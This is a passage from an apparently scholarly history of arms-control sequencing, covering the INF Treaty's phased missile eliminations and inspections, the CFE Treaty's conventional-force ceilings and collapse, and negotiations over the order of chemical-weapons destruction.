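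Bohlen and her co-authors, all former American officials, doubt that the Soviet Union would have agreed without the NATO deployment, which Brezhnev's moratorium was meant to prevent. The timing supports them, since Moscow rejected zero until American missiles were in Europe. But the main concessions came two years after the deployment began, from Gorbachev, a new leader who wanted to spend less on weapons and improve relations with the West. Bohlen and her co-authors also think the talks might have gone very differently if one of his predecessors had lived longer. It is therefore hard to tell how much NATO's missiles contributed to the result.

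### Articles IV and V

The treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988. From that day neither side could produce or flight-test the banned missiles, so the schedule began with a freeze. Article IV, as reproduced in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987), divided the elimination of intermediate-range missiles into two phases. Unlike SALT II, it required both parties to start reducing at once and to continue throughout each phase.

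The first phase lasted 29 months, until 1 November 1990. By then each side had to meet interim ceilings that counted missiles and launchers by the warheads they could carry:

| What the ceiling covered | Warheads | Equivalent in SS-20s | Example in American hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed launchers | 171 | 57 launchers | 42 cruise-missile launchers and 3 Pershing II launchers |
| Deployed missiles | 180 | 60 missiles | 180 missiles of either type |
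| All launchers, deployed or not | 200 | 66 launchers | 50 cruise-missile launchers |
| All missiles, deployed or not | 200 | 66 missiles | 200 missiles of either type |

If the treaty had counted only launchers, a limit of 57 per side would have allowed 171 Soviet warheads and up to 228 American ones. The separate limits on missiles also kept either side from storing a large reserve to reload its launchers.

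A fifth limit barred each party from increasing the share of ballistic missiles among its remaining intermediate-range missiles above the level of 1 November 1987. It affected only the United States, because the Soviet missiles it covered were all ballistic. The American share was 247 out of 689, or 36 percent, so a force of 200 could include at most 71 Pershing IIs. Washington could not scrap its cruise missiles first and keep the Pershing IIs, the weapons the Soviet Union feared most. Richter writes that the United States could still have fielded all 120 of its deployed Pershing IIs in November 1990, but this rule would have prevented that. The United States had only 66 in West Germany by then.

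The second phase gave both sides seven more months to eliminate everything that remained. It followed the first automatically, without the transition condition the United States had wanted in 1961.

Article V set a faster schedule for shorter-range missiles:

1. Within 90 days, each party moved its deployed missiles and all its launchers to elimination sites.
2. Within 12 months, it moved its stored missiles there too.
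3. Within 18 months, it destroyed them all.

Missiles and launchers had to go to separate sites at least 1,000 kilometres apart so that neither side could quickly reunite them. Because moving a missile takes less time than destroying it, the treaty could remove the immediate threat well before destruction was complete. The 1962 American outline had used supervised depots in a similar way.

The 90-day deadline for deployed shorter-range missiles applied in practice only to the Soviet Union, which disarmed first in this class of weapon. It had declared 387 deployed missiles, including 146 in East Germany and Czechoslovakia, while all American shorter-range missiles were already in storage.

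### Reciprocity of results

Richter calls the method "reciprocity of results", as opposed to reciprocity of each reduction step. The two sides agreed to reach the same level on the same date, even if their cuts along the way differed. If they had matched each other warhead for warhead, the United States would have run out of intermediate-range missiles while the Soviet Union could still deliver 1,440 warheads.

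His yearly figures show how the cuts proceeded. The last two columns give the warheads that the remaining intermediate-range missiles could carry.

| | Soviet missiles destroyed | American missiles destroyed | Soviet warheads left | American warheads left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, June 1988 | | | 2,117 | 677 |
| First year | 1,022 | 333 | 1,391 | 513 |
| Second year | 624 | 162 | 600 | 351 |
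| Ceiling of 1 November 1990 | | | 200 | 200 |
| End of third year | 200 | 351 | 0 | 0 |

The split between the first two years is approximate because some of Richter's dates do not match his yearly totals, but the overall pattern is clear. The Soviet Union destroyed three times as many missiles as the United States in the first year and almost four times as many in the second, and the United States destroyed more in the third. To meet the November ceiling, the Soviet Union had to eliminate at least 134 of its last 200 SS-20s in five months, and the United States at least 151 of its last 351 missiles.

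The Soviet lead shrank from about 3 to 1 at the start to 1.7 to 1 after two years, and the two sides became equal only under the interim ceiling. Richter's claim that the method maintained the military balance at every stage is therefore only loosely true. Under a strict reading of the balance principle, Moscow could have objected to every step. It could accept a steady loss of advantage in these missiles because both countries kept thousands of strategic warheads.

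The strategic forces that the treaty left in place also made it safer to eliminate all INF missiles, because a few hidden SS-20s would have added little to what the Soviet Union could already do.

### Inspections before and during destruction

The treaty required extensive disclosure before it required much destruction.

| Date | Transparency | Destruction |
|---|---|---|
| December 1987 | Exchange of data on missiles and sites as of 1 November | None required |
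| June 1988 | Treaty in force; updated data due within 30 days | Reductions must begin |
| 1 July to 29 August 1988 | Baseline inspections; factory monitoring begins | Deployed shorter-range missiles go to elimination sites |
| From 30 August 1988 | Short-notice inspections | Observed eliminations continue |
| 1 December 1989 | | All shorter-range missiles destroyed |
| 1 November 1990 | | Interim ceilings of 171, 180 and 200 warheads |
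| 1 June 1991 | Final closeout inspections continue into August | All intermediate-range missiles destroyed |
| 31 May 2001 | Inspections end | Ban continues |

The Soviet Union declared 5,439 missiles, launchers and other treaty-limited items at 130 sites, and the United States declared 2,332 at 31 sites, according to Harahan's *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty*, an official history of the American inspection agency. Richter reports that American teams made 129 inspections and Soviet teams made 31 during the 60-day baseline period. The inspections mostly confirmed the declarations.

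Khrushchev had refused this kind of access in 1961 because it would come before disarmament. Such access was less dangerous in 1988 because all the listed missiles were due for destruction within three years and the SS-20s could move away from their bases. Inspectors also had no general right to search the country for undeclared missiles. In terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, inspectors learned a good deal about compliance and relatively little that an enemy could use later.

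Destruction began before the baseline inspections were over. The Soviet Union blew up its first SS-20s that summer, and the United States destroyed its first Pershing IA on 8 September. Inspectors watched both sides crush, burn, explode or cut up missiles, and watched the Soviet Union launch 72 unarmed SS-20s to dispose of them. Closeout inspections then confirmed that former bases no longer held missiles or supported missile activities. The Soviet Union closed 50 sites in the first year and 36 in the second, while the United States closed seven in the first year and none in the second. The United States kept its Pershing II bases in West Germany active until the final year.

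Each side could also make 20 short-notice inspections a year while the eliminations lasted. An inspection team gave at least 16 hours' notice of its arrival, then chose a site, and the host country had nine hours to take the team there. By the end of May 1991, the United States had carried out more than 400 inspections of all types and the Soviet Union 230.

Factory monitoring was harder to arrange. The Votkinsk plant in Russia had assembled the SS-20 and was still assembling the SS-25, an intercontinental missile that the treaty allowed. The Soviet side disclosed only in the last weeks of negotiation that one stage looked almost the same in both missiles. According to Bohlen and colleagues, the treaty would have failed if the negotiators had not solved this problem.

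The treaty let the United States station up to 30 inspectors permanently outside the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk. They could check every vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile and look inside up to eight launch canisters a year, but they could not enter the plant. The Soviet Union received the same right at a former Pershing II motor plant in Utah. In March 1989, three railcars carrying missile stages left Votkinsk without going through the Americans' new X-ray scanner, because the Soviet side said the two governments had not yet approved it for use. The United States protested, and after five days of talks experts settled the matter without changing the treaty.

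These inspections did not track warheads, and the treaty had no rules for counting or dismantling them. Each side removed the warheads and guidance systems before sending its missiles for destruction, and could store the warheads or reuse them and their nuclear material in other weapons. The treaty therefore eliminated a class of missile without necessarily reducing either country's stock of warheads. The Soviet Union also converted some SS-20 bases for SS-25s.

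### Violation and withdrawal

Both sides finished on time, having destroyed 2,692 missiles and more than 1,100 launchers by mid-May 1991. Inspections continued for another ten years, until the treaty's 13-year limit on them ended on 31 May 2001. The ban had no end date, so each government then had to rely on satellites and other intelligence to monitor compliance.

Russia later became dissatisfied with a ban that applied to few of its neighbours. When the treaty was new, only eight other countries could produce missiles with ranges over 300 kilometres, according to estimates that Anderson and Nelson cite. By 2007 Russian critics were pointing to China's missiles and to American missile defences planned for Europe (Carnegie Endowment 2007). Moscow, with American support, proposed a worldwide version of the treaty, but no other country agreed to give up its missiles.

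The United States publicly accused Russia in 2014 of violating the treaty and repeated the accusation every year until 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*. The dispute concerned the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile that Washington said had a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Russia denied this and accused the United States of violations. Donald Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, though Pifer argued in *RIP INF* that he did not have to. The withdrawal took effect on 2 August 2019, six months after Washington suspended its obligations, and Russia left too.

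Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that the treaty would have banned, and in 2024 it sent a launcher for such missiles to the Philippines. Russia had promised not to deploy missiles of these ranges unless the United States did, but Washington said Russia already had several battalions of the 9M729 in service. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. It declared its deployment moratorium over in August 2025.

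The two-phase schedule contributed little to the treaty's collapse, since both sides had completed it more than twenty years before the United States accused Russia of a violation. The timetable for inspections is easier to criticise. Richter points out that after 2014 the two governments had no shared, up-to-date data to settle their dispute. However, continuing the same inspections for longer would probably not have uncovered the 9M729, because they covered declared former missile sites and a ballistic-missile plant. American intelligence found the missile without them, and Russia did not admit a violation even then.

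Anderson and Nelson put more of the blame on the treaty's rigidity. The limit of zero had made the unequal cuts of 1987 easier to accept, but it could not be adjusted as other countries built missiles. Once the eliminations were over, Russia could expect no further American cuts, only the continued absence of American missiles. If it wanted even a small force to match China's, it could persuade others to change the treaty, withdraw openly or cheat.

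## The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe and parity between blocs

The INF Treaty removed a class of missile from Europe but left the tanks and soldiers that NATO's nuclear weapons were meant to offset. NATO and Warsaw Pact governments had been trying to negotiate reductions in those forces since 30 October 1973, when they opened talks in Vienna on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR). The talks covered forces in West Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg on one side, and East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia on the other. They lasted more than fifteen years without producing an agreement.

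Neither side had much enthusiasm for the troop reduction talks. The Soviet Union wanted a European conference that would confirm the post-war borders, and NATO governments would attend only if there were also talks on troops. The Nixon administration also needed an answer to Senator Mike Mansfield, who wanted to bring American soldiers home. *Negotiating European Security* (Brady, 1981) explains that the administration could now argue for keeping them in Germany as bargaining chips. The Warsaw Pact insisted on leaving "balanced" out of the talks' official title because the word implied that the Pact would cut more, according to *Limiting Conventional Forces in Europe* (Bowman, 1985).

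### Equal ceilings against equal percentages

NATO's opening offer had two phases. In the first, the United States would withdraw 29,000 soldiers without their equipment, and the Soviet Union would withdraw a tank army of 68,000 soldiers and 1,700 tanks. By Western counts, the United States had 193,000 ground troops in the area and the Soviet Union had 460,000, so each would have withdrawn about 15 percent of its troops, but only the Soviet Union would have withdrawn tanks. In the second phase, both alliances would come down to an equal ceiling of 700,000 ground troops.

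The Warsaw Pact proposed that each alliance first remove 20,000 troops with their equipment and that every country then cut its forces by 15 percent, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *CFE Chronology*. Brady puts the whole reduction at about 17 percent, in three yearly stages.

Each formula suited the side that proposed it. NATO estimated that the Pact had 925,000 ground troops in the area against its own 777,000. An equal ceiling of 700,000 would have required the Pact to cut 225,000 troops and NATO 77,000. A 17 percent cut by both sides would have left the Pact ahead by about 123,000. NATO also pointed to geography, since Soviet soldiers would withdraw about 600 kilometres and American soldiers about 6,000. The Pact replied that the two sides were already equal and that NATO was trying to gain an advantage.

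The Pact also wanted a separate limit for each country, mainly because of West Germany, which supplied nearly half of NATO's troops in the area. Under a collective ceiling, West Germany could have enlarged its army whenever Belgian, British or American soldiers left. Bluth, who studied newly available archives on Pact policy, found that the Pact sought to preserve its advantages while limiting West German forces.

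### The quarrel over how many troops the Pact had

In June 1976 the Pact produced its own figures, which showed 805,000 ground troops, over 150,000 fewer than NATO counted. Two years later it agreed to NATO's ceiling of 700,000, but only if NATO accepted its troop figures.

| Ground troops in central Europe | Pact, by NATO's count | Pact, by its own count | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troops | 962,000 | 805,000 | about 791,000 |
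| Cut needed to reach 700,000 | 262,000 | 105,000 | 91,000 |
| Share of troops cut | 27% | 13% | 12% |

By the Pact's count, an equal ceiling and an equal-percentage cut gave almost the same result, so the Pact gave up little by conceding the formula. By NATO's count, the Pact would have had to cut nearly three times as many troops as NATO, so the dispute shifted from the formula to the starting troop counts.

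Part of the gap may have come from different counting rules. NATO counted everyone in an army uniform, while the Pact counted people in jobs it considered ground-force work. About 80,000 of the missing troops were Polish soldiers whom the Pact did not regard as active combat forces. Bowman was more concerned about some 50,000 missing Soviet troops, equivalent to more than four divisions. NATO asked for figures division by division. The Pact suspected that NATO wanted to learn how Pact forces were organised, much as Khrushchev had suspected in 1961. NATO could not promise that more detail would settle the matter.

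The proposed first step shrank during the talks. In December 1979 NATO proposed cutting 30,000 Soviet troops in exchange for 13,000 Americans, and in December 1985 it proposed cutting 11,500 in exchange for 5,000. The 1985 offer no longer required agreement on the baseline before the first cuts, but it required 30 inspections a year. The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets and US -- edging closer to an agreement at Vienna* called the offer a valid test of whether Soviet leaders would give up some secrecy to get the reductions they said they wanted, but considered the inspection demands excessive. The talks closed on 2 February 1989 without an agreement.

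An agreement might not have helped NATO much. Bowman argued that the number of soldiers was not the main cause of instability, and that NATO needed more of them to maintain and modernise its forces. By then NATO had also dropped its demand for cuts in Soviet tanks.

### Gorbachev's cuts and the new talks

In April 1986 Mikhail Gorbachev proposed reductions from the Atlantic to the Urals, which brought the western Soviet Union into the reduction area for the first time. He also said he would accept on-site inspection if necessary. The Warsaw Pact still wanted both sides to make the same cut of about 25 percent by the early 1990s.

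On 7 December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that the Soviet Union would cut 500,000 troops within two years, without waiting for NATO to act. It would also remove 10,000 tanks, 8,500 artillery pieces and 800 aircraft from its forces in Eastern Europe and the western Soviet Union. Osgood had recommended starting with a small unilateral concession, but this one was very large. The Soviet Union could make a concession this large because it had so many more tanks than NATO.

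In January 1989 the Warsaw Pact published new figures that showed "rough parity" with NATO, but the figures mattered less this time. A European diplomat quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* said that NATO was now more interested in agreeing on limits and how to verify them. If inspectors can count what each side has left, the two sides can agree on a final ceiling without first agreeing on how much each had at the start.

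The new talks, on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), opened on 9 March 1989. NATO proposed ceilings of 20,000 tanks and 28,000 armoured combat vehicles for each alliance, and on 23 May the Pact accepted both numbers, which meant making larger cuts than NATO in the weapons where its lead was greatest. Gorbachev had already promised to give up many of the tanks the Pact would have to cut, and a treaty would also limit NATO's. Bluth also found that Soviet commanders thought the conventional balance had been shifting towards the West during the 1980s, which would have made a ceiling on NATO more attractive.

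The negotiators also discussed limits on American and Soviet troops but dropped them in September 1990, after German unification and Soviet withdrawals had made them pointless. The 16 members of NATO and the six remaining members of the Warsaw Pact signed the treaty in Paris on 19 November 1990.

### Ceilings, zones and three deadlines

The treaty set equal ceilings for the two groups in five categories of weapon. It also limited any one country to roughly a third of the total for both groups, a rule that in practice affected only the Soviet Union. The holdings below come from an American government analysis of November 1991, printed with *CFE Treaty Called "Some Reasonable and Decent Fences"*, a statement by Woolsey, the chief American negotiator. NATO's figures include the weapons it inherited from East Germany.

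| | Ceiling per group | Limit for one country | Pact holdings | Pact cut | NATO holdings | NATO cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 20,000 | 13,300 | 32,600 | 12,600 | 24,400 | 5,200 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 30,000 | 20,000 | 43,600 | 13,600 | 34,200 | 4,400 |
| Artillery pieces | 20,000 | 13,700 | 25,800 | 5,800 | 20,700 | 2,500 |
| Combat aircraft | 6,800 | 5,150 | 8,400 | 1,600 | 5,700 | 0 |
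| Attack helicopters | 2,000 | 1,500 | 1,700 | 0 | 1,600 | 0 |

NATO's cuts are slightly larger than the ceilings required because its members set themselves national limits that added up to less.

Limits set only for the whole continent would have let either side mass its tanks along the German border. The treaty therefore divided Europe into zones, each with its own limits on ground weapons. The first three zones were nested, so a country could always move tanks outwards but could not concentrate them in the centre.

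| Zone | Tanks allowed in each group's active units |
|---|---|
| Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary | 7,500 |
| The above plus Britain, France, Italy, Denmark and the nearest Soviet military districts | 10,300 |
| The above plus Spain, Portugal and the Moscow and Volga-Ural districts | 11,800 |
| The flanks: Norway, Iceland, Greece, Turkey, Bulgaria, Romania and the northern and southern Soviet districts | 4,700 |

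Each group could keep up to 3,500 more tanks in storage. The flank limits prevented the Soviet Union from moving the tanks it withdrew from Germany to the borders of Norway and Turkey.

Each country calculated its reduction liability, the number of weapons it had to eliminate, by subtracting its national limit from its declared holdings. The treaty text, in the copy kept by FAS, then set three deadlines, counted from entry into force:

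1. 25 percent of the liability within 16 months.
2. 60 percent within 28 months.
3. All of it within 40 months.

The percentages applied to each country and each category separately. The Soviet Union had 8,508 tanks to eliminate, so it had to eliminate 2,127 by the first deadline and 5,105 by the second. The United States had 1,898 to eliminate, so its targets were 475 and 1,139. The treaty thus combined the two formulas from the MBFR talks by setting an equal ceiling and requiring each country to complete the same percentage of its cuts by each deadline. Unlike SALT II, which made the side with more weapons start first, the CFE schedule gave the same deadlines to every country that had cuts to make.

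The schedule required countries to destroy weapons but did not limit how many they held. The group ceilings took effect only after 40 months, and until then a country could add new weapons while it destroyed old ones. According to the American government's commentary, published as FAS's *Article VI*, the phases were meant to stop countries from leaving the destruction until the end. As in START I, each phase followed the last automatically.

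Inspection again came before most of the destruction. For the first 120 days, while inspectors checked the opening declarations, each country could operate only two destruction sites. After that it could run up to 20 at once, few enough for the other group to watch them all. Each country had to destroy weapons it had declared in the area when it signed, so that it could not bring in scrap from elsewhere and count it toward its reductions.

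### Which countries had to cut

| All five categories together | Holdings | National limit | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 76,383 | 52,975 | 23,427 |
| Romania | 10,260 | 5,500 | 4,867 |
| Poland | 8,107 | 6,080 | 2,128 |
| United States | 15,235 | 13,172 | 2,382 |
| West Germany | 11,123 | 11,523 | 560 |
| Former East German forces | 10,675 | 0 | 10,675 |
| France | 7,997 | 7,570 | 528 |
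| Britain | 6,237 | 6,111 | 200 |
| Turkey | 8,216 | 10,231 | 28 |

Some cuts are larger than the difference between a country's total holdings and its total limit because a country could not use spare room under its helicopter limit to keep extra tanks.

Nearly nine-tenths of NATO's cut consisted of East German weapons. The other NATO members could also pass newer equipment to an ally, which would destroy its own older equipment. The United States planned to hand over 1,993 tanks this way, more than the treaty required it to cut, so it expected to destroy nothing itself. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991) remarked that a ratio of 23,000 Soviet weapons to zero American ones would probably never occur again in arms control.

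### The weapons moved before signature

The Soviet cut could have been much larger. In 1990 American officials told the committee to expect the Soviet Union to destroy about 100,000 weapons. But before signing, Moscow moved 57,300 tanks, guns and other treaty-limited weapons east of the Urals, outside the treaty area. This was legal because the treaty counted only the weapons in the area at signature.

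American intelligence lost track of the move. Some NATO officials at first suspected the Soviet Union of understating its holdings by up to 40,000 weapons, but three months later American estimates were within about 3,000 of the Soviet declaration. The committee found several reasons for the move, including Gorbachev's unilateral cuts, Soviet agreements to leave Eastern Europe, and a wish to avoid destroying equipment. It thought only faster negotiations could have prevented the move.

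The move did serve one purpose of the treaty, since a tank more than 1,500 miles from NATO's border is of little use in a surprise attack. But the Soviet Union could bring the equipment back. In June 1991 Moscow promised not to store it in a way that allowed a rapid return, and to eliminate at least 14,500 of the weapons. Russia missed the deadline for eliminating them at the end of 1995 and received an extension to 2000. The other parties also made the target easier to meet by letting Russia count weapons ruined by the weather ("the influence of atmospheric factors").

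The Soviet Union had also transferred three army divisions to its navy and declared that the treaty did not cover them. This claim affected about 3,500 tanks, armoured vehicles and guns, and no other signatory accepted it. The United States refused to put the treaty to the Senate until Moscow backed down. In the settlement of 14 June 1991, the Soviet Union kept the naval units but agreed to cut its other forces by the same number of weapons. It would destroy half of these inside the treaty area and could move the other half beyond the Urals if it destroyed an equal number there.

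### Results by the deadline

The Soviet Union broke up before the treaty took effect. On 15 May 1992 the successor states with territory in the treaty area met in Tashkent and divided the Soviet limits among themselves. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania stayed outside the treaty. The 40-month reduction period began on 17 July 1992 and ended in November 1995. An official American inspection history, reproduced by FAS, records the changes during that period.

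| Weapons in the treaty area | July 1992 | November 1995 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 12,846 | 4,718 | −63% |
| Germany | 22,300 | 8,599 | −61% |
| Romania | 10,603 | 5,308 | −50% |
| Russia | 42,692 | 25,356 | −41% |
| Ukraine | 18,341 | 13,950 | −24% |
| France | 8,219 | 7,080 | −14% |

Russia, Ukraine and Belarus had not finished their cuts by the deadline. Even so, by May 1996 the parties had eliminated more than 58,000 weapons, about 12,000 more than the 1991 figures required, and carried out over 2,500 inspections.

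The treaty did not cause all of this. The United States sent many of its tanks to the Gulf War or took them home, and Russia could not afford the army it had inherited. The encyclopedia entry *CFE Treaty* concludes that the new military balance would probably have emerged anyway. That is plausible for the withdrawals, which began before the treaty was signed, but less convincing for the destruction of weapons. The Soviet Union kept 57,300 weapons beyond the Urals, which suggests it would have kept many of the others if it had been free to.

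### Parity after one bloc dissolved

The Warsaw Pact's military structure dissolved on 1 April 1991, more than a year before the reductions began, but the treaty's limits were still based on the assumption that Poland's tanks would fight alongside Russia's. A Congressional Budget Office memorandum printed with Woolsey's statement estimated that the Pact's ground forces in central Europe were about 1.5 times as strong as NATO's in 1988, but that NATO's would be about 1.7 times as strong as the Soviet Union's alone once the treaty was carried out.

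NATO's enlargement made the problem worse. By 2004 all of the Soviet Union's former Pact allies had joined. If each had kept its 1990 limit, NATO members would have been entitled to nearly 102,000 weapons, and the Soviet successor states in the treaty to about 53,000 together. The treaty's Eastern and Western groups would still have been equal on paper. A negotiator quoted in Zellner and Dunay's *When the Past Meets the Future* (1998) called membership of both NATO and the Eastern group "political science fiction".

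Russia's first complaint was about the flanks. The 1990 rules allowed it only 4,360 ground weapons in its northern and southern districts, and the southern district had become a troubled border region that included Chechnya. In 1993 Boris Yeltsin asked the other parties to lift the limits, and in November 1995 Russia failed to meet them. In May 1996 the parties agreed to shrink the flank zone and let Russia keep 8,716 weapons in the original area until 1999 and 7,900 after that. Georgia, Ukraine, Azerbaijan and Moldova feared that the change would legitimise Russian troops on their territory and ratified it only at the last minute.

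In the negotiations to adapt the whole treaty, Russia wanted a collective ceiling for NATO. Existing members would then have had to give up weapons to make room for each new member, which Zellner and Dunay thought would probably have stopped enlargement after the first round. NATO proposed to abolish the groups and give every country a national ceiling, plus a territorial ceiling that also counted foreign forces on its soil. The adapted treaty, signed in Istanbul on 19 November 1999, followed NATO's approach.

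The adapted treaty never entered into force because of a new dispute over sequencing. At Istanbul, Russia had also promised to withdraw its forces from Moldova and reduce those in Georgia, and NATO members would not ratify the treaty until Russia had done so. Russia, which did ratify, replied that the promises were political commitments unrelated to ratification, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The promises were in annexes to the conference's final act, not in the adapted treaty itself, so each side could insist that the other go first.

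On 14 July 2007 Russia announced that it would suspend the original treaty, and in December it stopped sending data and accepting inspectors. It wanted lower ceilings for NATO and limits on the Baltic states, which had joined NATO but belonged to neither version of the treaty. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2022) calls Russia's argument about NATO's numbers false, because the limits had always applied to the treaty's Western group and the newer members were never in it. This is legally correct, but it does not address the complaint that the groups no longer matched the alliances. Russia's military position was also better than the limits suggested, since by November 1995 the United States had only about a third of the weapons it was allowed.

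NATO countries kept giving Russia data and access for almost four years, until November 2011. Russia left the treaty's consultative group in 2015. In 2023, the year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it withdrew from the treaty, and NATO members suspended their participation in response.

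## The Chemical Weapons Convention's order of destruction

In the CFE talks, two alliances divided the cuts between them. Diplomats in Geneva were drafting a worldwide ban on chemical weapons at the same time, and they needed a schedule that could apply to any number of states. Only the United States and the Soviet Union acknowledged having chemical weapons. Another 10 to 20 countries were suspected of having them, according to *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990), a guide to the talks written for the UN's disarmament research institute.

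The negotiators agreed that destruction should take ten years, but not on how to divide the cuts among those years. Suppose one state has 40,000 tons and another has 1,500, and that a stock below 1,000 tons has no military use. If each destroys a ninth of its original stock in each of nine annual steps, the small holder is down to 1,000 tons after the third step, while the large holder still has more than 4,000 after the eighth. Equal-percentage cuts would leave the small holder without a militarily useful stock about five years before the large one.

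Having some weapons to retaliate with seemed important because gas weakens even an army that survives it. Protective equipment greatly reduces a unit's ability to fight, according to a French National Assembly document on an arsenal of about 50,000 tonnes facing the Atlantic alliance. If only one side has chemical weapons, its opponent has to fight in protective suits while its own troops do not.

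States that stayed outside the treaty were another worry. Iraq had used mustard gas and nerve agents against Iran during the 1980s even though both countries had joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of such weapons in war. The UN Security Council did not threaten further measures until 1988.

### France's security stocks

In 1985 France proposed dividing the ten-year destruction period into stages, with a condition to be met before moving from one to the next. The largest holders would reach parity by the end of the fifth year, and participating countries could keep a militarily significant stock until the eighth.

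France went further in its *Working paper on the maintenance of security balance among all the parties* (1987). As Bernauer describes the plan, any party could keep or build a "security stock" of 1,000 to 2,000 tons and would destroy it only in the last two years. It could make the weapons at one plant, under international inspection, and store them at up to five secret locations. It would give the inspectors a sealed list of the locations, which they could open only if they needed to check a suspicion on site, such as that the stock was too large.

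The envelope was meant to address the fear of exposure. France argued that early disclosure would make a small stock easy to attack, and that some governments might "forget" to declare weapons in high-security areas. The Soviet Union had held a similar view until 1986, when it dropped its demand to reveal each storage site only about a year before emptying it.

Almost every other delegation objected to the French plan. The draft treaty banned production from the first day, while France would have let states that had never had chemical weapons start making them. If 20 countries had each built 1,500 tons under the plan, they would have added 30,000 tons, more than the whole American stockpile. President François Mitterrand withdrew the proposal at the UN in September 1988 and said that France had no chemical weapons.

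France had considered two other remedies but thought agreement on either unlikely. One was for the United States and the Soviet Union to make large cuts before the convention bound anyone else, which they later tried. The other was for them to make large cuts during the first five of the ten years, which two of France's allies proposed.

### What "levelling out" first meant

In the negotiating record of the late 1980s, "levelling out" meant that every holder would have roughly the same amount left after a certain number of years. The larger holders would therefore have to destroy most of their weapons first.

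The clearest version came in March 1988 from the Federal Republic of Germany and Italy, in *The order of destruction of chemical weapons* (1988). States above a certain threshold would come down to an equal level within five years, by destroying each year

$$X = \frac{A_1 - A_2}{5},$$

where $A_1$ is the declared stock and $A_2$ the common level. Smaller holders would wait. After a review conference, every holder would destroy a fifth of what it had left in each of the remaining five years. The paper left $A_2$ blank. If it were 2,000 tons, a state with 40,000 would destroy 7,600 a year and a state with 28,000 would destroy 5,200. A state with 1,000 would destroy nothing until the sixth year.

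The United States and the Soviet Union preferred to equalize their stocks later. By mid-1989 they had agreed in principle to do so in the eighth year and destroy the rest in the last two. France had already complained that the ninth year, which Moscow had suggested in 1987, was too late.

Some delegations were already using the term "levelling out" loosely. One draft combined it with a rule that each state destroy at least a ninth of its original stock every year. If two states with 40,000 and 28,000 tons destroyed only the minimum, they would have about 4,400 and 3,100 tons left after eight years. The difference between the stocks would shrink because both had shrunk, but their ratio would stay the same.

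Levelling out in the strict sense also required a way to compare stocks, since a ton of nerve agent can kill far more people than a ton of mustard gas. China proposed multiplying each agent's weight by its toxicity. Belgium, in *Order of elimination of chemical weapons stocks* (1986), suggested converting lethal agents into equivalent weights of mustard gas. Mongolia thought such conversions were too complicated and wanted to count weight alone, within categories of similar weapons.

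### The last 2 percent

On 25 September 1989 President George H. W. Bush told the UN General Assembly that the United States would destroy 98 percent of its stock within eight years of the convention's entry into force if the Soviet Union joined. The United States would destroy the last 2 percent within two more years, but only if every state able to make chemical weapons had joined by then. Bernauer put that remainder at 500 to 800 tons. Bush also proposed that the two countries destroy more than 80 percent of their stocks without waiting for the convention.

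American officials argued that if the superpowers disarmed completely beforehand, other states would have less reason to join. The retained stock would also have been insurance against states that stayed out. But under the condition, a single state could have blocked the destruction of the retained American weapons by refusing to join. Nobody had defined a state "able to make" chemical weapons, and many countries with a modern chemical industry might have qualified.

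The Soviet Union rejected the condition and offered to go further, with an immediate end to production and the radical reduction or total destruction of both stockpiles. Bernauer saw little new in either offer. Congress had already ordered the army to destroy most of its older weapons, and the United States still planned to build binary weapons, which mix two less toxic chemicals on the way to the target. The Soviet Union had stopped production in 1987 and had no plant for destroying its weapons.

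Egypt and North Korea never joined the convention, and Israel signed it without ratifying. Under Bush's condition, the United States would probably have kept its 2 percent indefinitely.

### The 1990 chemical accord

Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a bilateral agreement in Washington on 1 June 1990. Its text, the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Agreement on Destruction and Non-Production of Chemical Weapons* (1990), set out these steps:

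1. Both countries stop production when the agreement enters into force.
2. Both begin destroying weapons by the end of 1992.
3. Each has destroyed at least half its stock by the end of 1999.
4. Each has no more than 5,000 tons by the end of 2002.
5. Each has no more than 500 tons by the end of the convention's eighth year.

The Soviet Union had about 40,000 tons and the United States about 28,000, so destroying half would have left them with 20,000 and 14,000. To reach 5,000, the Soviet Union would then have had to destroy another 15,000 tons and the United States 9,000. The accord thus levelled out the stockpiles in the original sense of the term, beginning with an equal-percentage cut and ending with an equal ceiling, as the nuclear treaties of the time did.

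The agreement also protected each country against the other's delays. If one fell behind in destroying its weapons, the other could slow to the same pace. This kept either country from disarming far ahead of the other, but a plant breakdown in one could have slowed destruction in both.

The 500 tons replaced the 2 percent in Bush's proposal. A special conference in the eighth year would decide whether enough states had joined to justify destroying the rest. Going ahead required a majority of the parties attending, including every attending state that had publicly admitted possessing chemical weapons by the end of 1991 and had joined the convention promptly. Each superpower would have had a veto, as would any secret possessor that admitted its weapons in time, which gave such states a small incentive to come forward.

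The accord never entered into force. In May 1991 Bush dropped the condition on the last 2 percent and promised to destroy the whole American stock within ten years of the convention's entry into force. He also gave up the right to retaliate with chemical weapons once the convention applied. According to conference proceedings posted by The Trench (2018), better relations between Washington and Moscow had made the two big arsenals less frightening and a global ban therefore somewhat less urgent, but the Gulf War, which ended that February, pushed the Geneva talks to a conclusion.

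### The schedule in Part IV(A)

The negotiators finished the convention in September 1992, and 130 countries signed it in Paris the following January. Hungary became the 65th country to ratify it on 31 October 1996, which set its entry into force for 29 April 1997, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1996). Ratifications by smaller states had therefore fixed the date before either of the large holders, the United States and Russia, had ratified.

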